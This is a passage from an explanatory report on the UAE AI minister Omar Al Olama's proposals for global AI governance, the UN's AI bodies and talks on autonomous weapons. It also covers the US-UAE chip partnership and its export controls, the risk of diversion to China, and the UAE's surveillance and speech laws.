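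Reporters understood that phrase in different ways. The National wrote that he believed an independent judiciary must be formed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reported that he called for independent judicial mechanisms to oversee AI across borders. In the United Nations transcript, which is machine-generated and unofficial, he says that an independent judiciary would ensure that institutions like the UN can shape AI's future and be its custodians. That supports neither report. He did not propose a court, or mention judges, jurisdiction or who could bring a case. He was most likely comparing the UN's role to that of the courts.

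The analogy with the separation of powers is loose. Separating powers normally means dividing authority among bodies that can check one another, but a billion people using the same chatbot have no authority over the company that runs it. Putting a data centre in Africa changes where the machines are, but their owner still controls them. An independent judiciary must be able to rule against the powerful, yet the UN Security Council gives five countries a veto. The International Court of Justice can settle disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, so nobody could sue an AI company there.

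In the state news agency's account, which Al Bayan carried, Al Olama urged countries to move from regulating technology to governing its effects, and from focusing on models to considering the wider systems around them. Those words are not in the transcript, but delegations could also submit written statements, so the agency may have used a longer text. This position is closer to his domestic views than the speech was, and it has the same weakness when the effect is a catastrophe.

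### What exists and what does not

Al Olama also helped to design the UN's institutions for AI as one of 39 members of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The members considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce but did not recommend one at that stage, though they thought it might become necessary if the risks grew.

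Because the report was collective, it is hard to tell which ideas were Al Olama's. The report is much more modest than the essay he had published eight months earlier, contains nothing like Asimov's laws, and has had more effect.

| Body or agreement | Status in December 2026 | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Exists, with 40 experts | Assesses evidence but does not recommend policies |
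| UN Global Dialogue | Exists; meets next in New York in May 2027 | Hosts discussion |
| Skills network | Starting; more than 20 countries had nominated centres by July | Shares training and expertise |
| Global fund for AI | Proposed | Would pay for skills, data and computing power |
| International AI agency | Does not exist | Would monitor and enforce |
| Universal basic laws | Al Olama's proposal | Nothing yet |
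| "Independent judiciary" for AI | A phrase in his speech | Nothing yet |

None of the existing bodies can inspect a developer or order a company to withdraw a model. That could eventually change, since The Stack saw signs that UN leaders would push for the May meeting to start considering a treaty.

### Autonomous weapons

Al Olama made his most specific request to other governments in October 2026, when he said that the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, according to Christou. For more than ten years, states have been discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Since 2017, a group of government experts has led these discussions under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group agrees that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, according to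 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It has not settled whether new binding rules are needed.

The talks made limited progress in the autumn of 2026. In September, 128 countries agreed on a non-binding text in Geneva, which human rights groups criticised for weakening the protection of civilians, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*. Ministers and UN officials then asked states to begin negotiating a treaty at a review conference in November (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The conference produced a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, and Russia's opposition had weakened the result, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*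 (2026). Guterres, who had wanted a binding agreement by 2026, called again for urgent negotiations on 24 November, as Deeb (2026) reported in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*.

Armies may already be using autonomous weapons. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that the fighting with India that May was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used them against another (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He was speaking for one side in that conflict, so his claim needs some caution.

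Al Olama is right that the major powers matter most here. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty, and the United States, Israel and Russia have all resisted negotiations, according to Common Dreams. The alternative is for willing countries to go ahead without them, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

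The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people is a better precedent for his argument than Chernobyl. States added it to the same convention before armies had deployed such lasers widely, and all three of those powers accepted it. But blinding lasers were easy to define, and few generals thought they needed them. Autonomy is harder to ban because it is largely software, and an update may be enough to let a drone that now needs a human's approval operate without it.

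### Who would agree?

The United States is the largest obstacle to a global agreement. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He rejected global AI governance again in February 2026, at the Delhi summit where Al Olama defended gradual restriction. Kratsios worries that bureaucracy will hold back a useful technology, and Al Olama makes a very similar argument about domestic rules.

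Al Olama does not seem to have answered the American position directly, perhaps because the UAE needs American chips, but his essay implies that no country, however powerful, can protect itself alone. Guterres gave a fuller reply in Geneva. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, which implies that rules help a technology spread.

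Some critics think the great powers will never accept limits, whatever they say. *AI is too big to slow in a geopolitical race* (2026), a Reuters commentary in Oman Observer, suggested that if AI is powerful enough to end humanity, it may already be too powerful to slow down. EurAsian Times described a less hopeless problem, in which the leading powers see the value of limits on AI weapons but none trusts the others to go first. The United States and China took one small step in November 2024, when their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise required them to give up little, and nobody can verify it. A promise to limit a valuable technology would need inspection, which Al Olama's universal laws lack.

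European governments were more willing to consider binding rules. Luxembourg's prime minister told the Geneva meeting that countries must be ready to adopt them wherever voluntary principles fall short, and gave military AI as his example. Spain's minister asked for independent evaluation and shared standards. The European Union wants international rules, as Al Olama does, but its AI Act already places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, while he prefers light domestic regulation.

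The G77, a large group of developing countries, had other priorities. Uruguay, speaking for the group and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for training, finance and technology transfer. It also argued that global governance would fail if only technologically strong countries shaped it. China's minister backed the UN as the main channel and stressed every country's equal right to develop AI. Al Olama's remarks on access and infrastructure would have pleased this audience, but widening access to a dangerous model does not reduce its risks.

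Nuclear diplomacy offers one way to combine these demands. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI might offer poorer countries computing power and advanced models if they accept common safety tests, which the countries that build the models would also have to accept. Al Olama has called for both wider access and stronger oversight, but he does not appear to have proposed making one a condition of the other.

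## How the stance serves the UAE's bid to be a trusted AI partner

The UAE has already made a bargain of this kind, in which the United States sells it advanced chips and it accepts controls on who may use them. Al Olama's government wants the UAE to be a trusted AI partner, meaning that others trust its safeguards enough to sell it advanced chips or entrust it with models and data.

The UAE needs to be trusted because it cannot build an AI industry alone. No company in the UAE makes advanced AI chips. Abu Dhabi has produced its own language models, including the Arabic model Jais, but the strongest models come from American companies. The country also needs foreign researchers, and it needs foreign customers because its roughly 11 million residents could never use all the computing power it plans to build. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible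 export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

Officials present regulation as a way to attract companies. Al Olama's World Economic Forum profile credits "effective regulation", along with data and infrastructure, with making the UAE a "prime test-bed" for AI. In Delhi, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he said that many of the country's rules are compatible with American ones, which would save American companies some of the cost of adapting their products.

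Light rules probably matter less to researchers. Al Olama told Bloomberg in February 2024 that 120,000 people worked in AI or related industries in the UAE, up from 30,000 two years earlier (World Government Summit). He attributed at least some of that growth to other countries' visa restrictions, according to the headline of Gordon and Murray (2023), *UAE's AI industry is benefiting from visa restrictions elsewhere*. At a later summit he said that a focus on quality of life builds trust in AI and persuades people to stay (Badam, *Goal of AI should be to improve quality of life*).

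Neither Al Olama nor his colleagues seem to have said that they promote international rules to reassure foreign governments, so the link between global governance and trust is an inference. It is plausible, since a country that asks for rules looks less likely to abuse a powerful technology. The stance is unlikely to have helped in Washington, where the Trump administration rejects global AI governance. Europe and the developing world are the more likely audience. When the UAE's president visited Germany in September 2026, Al Olama called his country a trusted and influential partner and spoke of working together on AI, according to Al Bayan, but he did not mention regulation.

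### The UAE as host

Al Olama does much of this work at public events. On 12 February 2024, he interviewed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the World Governments Summit. According to NVIDIA, Huang argued that every country should own "the production of their own intelligence", starting with a language model trained on its own culture and data. Al Olama replied that the UAE completely subscribed to that vision and was "mobilizing compute". The Circuit's *Jensen Huang* (2024) called the appearance a strong sales pitch, which seems fair, because countries that follow Huang's advice will buy many of the chips his company sells. The same day, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced a data centre with Nvidia.

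Altman made his sandbox suggestion by video at the same summit the next day. According to the original report, Newman's *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (2024), he thought it very hard to get the rules right "in a vacuum" and wanted a "contained way" to let people try future technology and learn what went wrong. He also called for an international oversight body, as both he and Al Olama had done before, according to The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024).

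The sandbox idea suits Al Olama because it joins his two arguments. Companies would get a place to experiment, and the host would get a say in the rules that followed. But a country that earns money from the experiments has a reason to conclude that they went well, so other governments would want their own observers. The sandbox also remains mostly a proposal, since none of the RegLab projects the government has published as examples is a general-purpose model.

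In Delhi two years later, Al Olama compared the UAE to Switzerland, where rivals could meet during the Cold War to discuss which uses of nuclear weapons were acceptable. He said the UAE could amplify the voices of countries left out of AI talks, including those in Latin America and the Caribbean, and complained that only 20 or 25 countries had taken part in some earlier talks. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, confirmed part of this from the same stage, saying that only four of the region's 33 countries had an AI strategy when her government began work on its own. But she had gone to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for help. Five months later the UN Global Dialogue offered every member state a place, so the UAE is one convener among several.

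Switzerland is also a strange comparison for the UAE, which has sided with the United States. "We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said of its commitment to American technology, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. A host does not have to be neutral. Qatar, for example, has mediated between the United States and its enemies while housing a large American air base. But Chinese officials have good reason to be wary of a host that discusses with Washington which Chinese companies it may work with.

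### Chips in return for controls

The UAE took that side under pressure. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the US House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. He alleged that G42 had ties to Huawei and to companies linked to China's military, which G42 denied. The next month G42's chief executive said the company would scale back in China to satisfy Washington.

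Al Olama had not yet gone that far. That same week he called the UAE a "very strong partner" of the United States but would not rule out Chinese companies, saying that nobody could claim to need one and not the other. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, reportedly after G42 had agreed to drop its Chinese partnerships. By June he was predicting "complete alignment" with the United States on AI (Harris, 2024, *'Selective' UAE courting US, not China, on AI*). He also accepted that American fears about chips reaching China were valid, saying that "sometimes you are a victim of the neighborhood you are in" (Bloomberg, 2024, *UAE Minister Says US Concerns Over Chip Supplies to China Valid*). His public position seems to have shifted only after the deal.

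In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced an AI partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Its centrepiece is a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes the protections, which include regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments.

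Months after the visit, the Commerce Department had still not issued the new chip licences, and Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*. The company already had permission for the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and in September 2025 it received permission for 60,400 more. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* gives the second figure as a number of GB300 chips, which are newer and far more powerful. This is probably a mistake, because the Abu Dhabi Media Office gives an official total of just over 80,000 A100-class chips, which fits only if both figures are counted in A100s.

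G42 had to wait longer. In October 2025, after reports that the first approvals had left it out, the company told Semafor (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025) that it had "gold-standard" protections against diversion to China. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. In January 2026, the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, computing power and critical minerals. In May, a year after the governments announced the partnership, Al Otaiba confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips under it.

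The largest change came on 10 July 2026, when the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favourable export category. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced AI chips in the country without a licence. Everyone else still needs one, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review cautioned that many reports had overstated the change.

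G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply again, but the rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. This is awkward for a government that endorsed Huang's vision of national ownership, because its leading AI company may have to become a US company instead of an Emirati one to be sure of getting chips.

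The campus is also behind its more ambitious timetable. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts in 2026, but in late October EconoTimes still reported the original target of 200 megawatts by year-end.

### Who checks, and what earned the trust

| Commitment | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42's assurance agreement, April 2024 | Cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI | Both governments helped to shape it, but no inspector is public |
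| May 2025 partnership | Physical and digital security of American technology | Auditors, third parties and both governments |
| G42's export approval, November 2025 | Security and reporting | The US Bureau of Industry and Security |
| G42's "Common Operating Picture", a pilot | Live tracking of work done on American chips | G42 runs it for US partners to view |
| Pax Silica, January 2026 | Secure supply chains | Nobody, as it is a political declaration |
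| Export rule, July 2026 | Which organisations may receive chips without a licence | The same US bureau, which has an officer in the UAE |

Al Olama's views on regulation seem to have played little part in winning these approvals. The Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the UAE's military cooperation, trade, investment and export controls, but not its rules on AI. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that the department mentioned the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

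Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received the same allowance of 35,000 chips as G42 on the same day, with the same kind of conditions. Nothing unique to the UAE's AI regulation can explain Humain's approval. The Middle East Institute (2026) saw both sales as part of a broader American policy of "compute diplomacy", which uses access to chips to strengthen alliances.

Light rules may still have helped a little. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser on the Delhi panel, wanted to free AI companies from red tape, and he called the UAE partnership a "template" for others. An administration with that view would probably have objected to a partner that placed heavy obligations on American developers. But it asked for audits, reports and a say in who could use the chips, and did not treat light rules as a reason for trust. Microsoft likewise credited its licences largely to its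 work on cybersecurity and national security.

These controls are hard to reconcile with use-based regulation. They apply to chips before anyone knows whether a hospital or a hacker will use them, which is much closer to regulating AI itself. They are also stricter than anything the UAE requires of a company that releases a general-purpose model. Al Olama could fairly reply that they are meant to restrict exports rather than govern AI as a whole. Their main purpose is to keep American technology away from China, so a company could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model.

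### Chips and China

American critics doubt that the controls will hold. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Guards and regular inventory counts can make smuggling harder at a large campus.

It is harder to stop a Chinese company from using chips that never leave the building, because an inspector who counted them would find none missing. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* ("Trump unblocks chips for the Emirates despite the Chinese risk"), reported critics' fear that Beijing could end up renting the campus's computing power.

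G42's Common Operating Picture is meant to deal with this. According to the embassy, it uses cryptography to track every job and every token, the unit of text that a model processes, so that American partners can see in real time whether an unauthorised user has gained access. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, praised it as a way to give policymakers "total transparency", but called it voluntary. Its weakness is that the company under suspicion supplies the evidence. Even a perfect record of G42's customers would not show that one of them was a shell company acting for someone else.

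Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different concern about the July rule. The Commerce Department had promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The investment makes American approval weaker evidence that the UAE's safeguards are good, though it does not prove that money influenced the rule.

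Al Otaiba responded to the general worry about diversion in a Fox News article, citing the UAE's export control office, its 25 years of handling American weapons and its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. The nuclear agreement is the best of these precedents because the UAE gave up the right to enrich uranium, a stricter promise than most countries have made. But the IAEA, which is independent of both governments, checks that promise, and the AI campus has no equivalent inspector. The third parties who validate the campus's security do not seem to have published any findings, and both governments want the project to succeed.

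Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the July rule would improve security and called some commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may be right in one respect, since a company with a valuable approval has more to lose by breaking the rules. The expiry date strengthens the incentive to comply.

Trust also depends on physical security and reliable supply, which an audit cannot guarantee. The war with Iran showed that data centres in the Gulf need protection from attack, and Al Otaiba has said that the UAE will harden its infrastructure and close "the gaps that were exposed". The country also relies heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. When Huang resigned from the company in November 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described the upheaval as a threat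 to the whole region's plans. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to NPR.

### Light for companies, heavy for citizens

Rights groups object more to the UAE's own conduct than to what it might let China do. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that links in text messages sent to Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, would have installed spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group on his phone. The researchers concluded that the UAE government was probably responsible. In 2018 a court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

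In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the UAE government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track its users' conversations and movements. Company records linked the app to G42. ToTok's makers denied that it was a spying tool. In 2021 the UAE's foreign ministry called separate allegations that the country had spied on journalists "categorically false". The ToTok report matters because G42 now seeks the trust of foreign customers, who would have to store their data with it.

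Human Rights Watch has criticised the UAE's 2021 cybercrime law for restricting speech. The law punishes anyone who spreads false news or rumours online that contradict official statements with at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000. Both minimums double if the post turns public opinion against the authorities or appears during a crisis. The data protection law passed the same year exempts government bodies that handle personal data, so it would do little to limit state surveillance even if the government finished it.

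These laws partly support the charge that the UAE regulates companies lightly and citizens strictly. A developer can release an untested general-purpose model without breaking any AI-specific federal rule, while a resident who shares a false rumour about it could go to prison. But companies face strict duties for robotaxis and medical AI, and the cybercrime law applies to them too. Al Olama sees the control of misinformation as a strength. He told CNBC that the UAE's rules stop AI from spreading it, according to Al Bayan, but did not say who decides what counts as misinformation.

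The other gap is in independent oversight. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's expert on the independence of judges, visited the UAE in 2014 and reported that the executive still had de facto control of the courts. Her report is old but relevant to a minister who spoke in Geneva of the need for an "independent judiciary". Al Hammadi gave the government's answer at Davos, saying that faster regulation "must strengthen constitutional safeguards, equality and human accountability", according to the UAE Cabinet. That is a good standard, but citizens need courts and a press that can tell the government when it has fallen short.

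The speech laws may also make it harder to recruit researchers. In *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, Xing, who runs Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university, told Goldman (2025) that the university was an "ambassador center" for American research norms, including intellectual freedom. A computer scientist there can probably publish freely on model design, but one who studies government surveillance would have more to fear from those laws.

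Few of these critics, in Washington or in the rights groups, discuss Al Olama by name, and he did not run ToTok or sentence Mansoor. The UAE's record does bear on his preference for adopting AI first and restricting it later, though it does not show that a health regulator is the wrong body to supervise medical AI. Adopting first works only if officials hear about harm early, and they often hear about it from journalists, researchers and people with a grievance. If a ministry's AI system wrongly cut off people's benefits, the victims would have to accuse the government in public, and under the cybercrime law they might reasonably decide to keep quiet.
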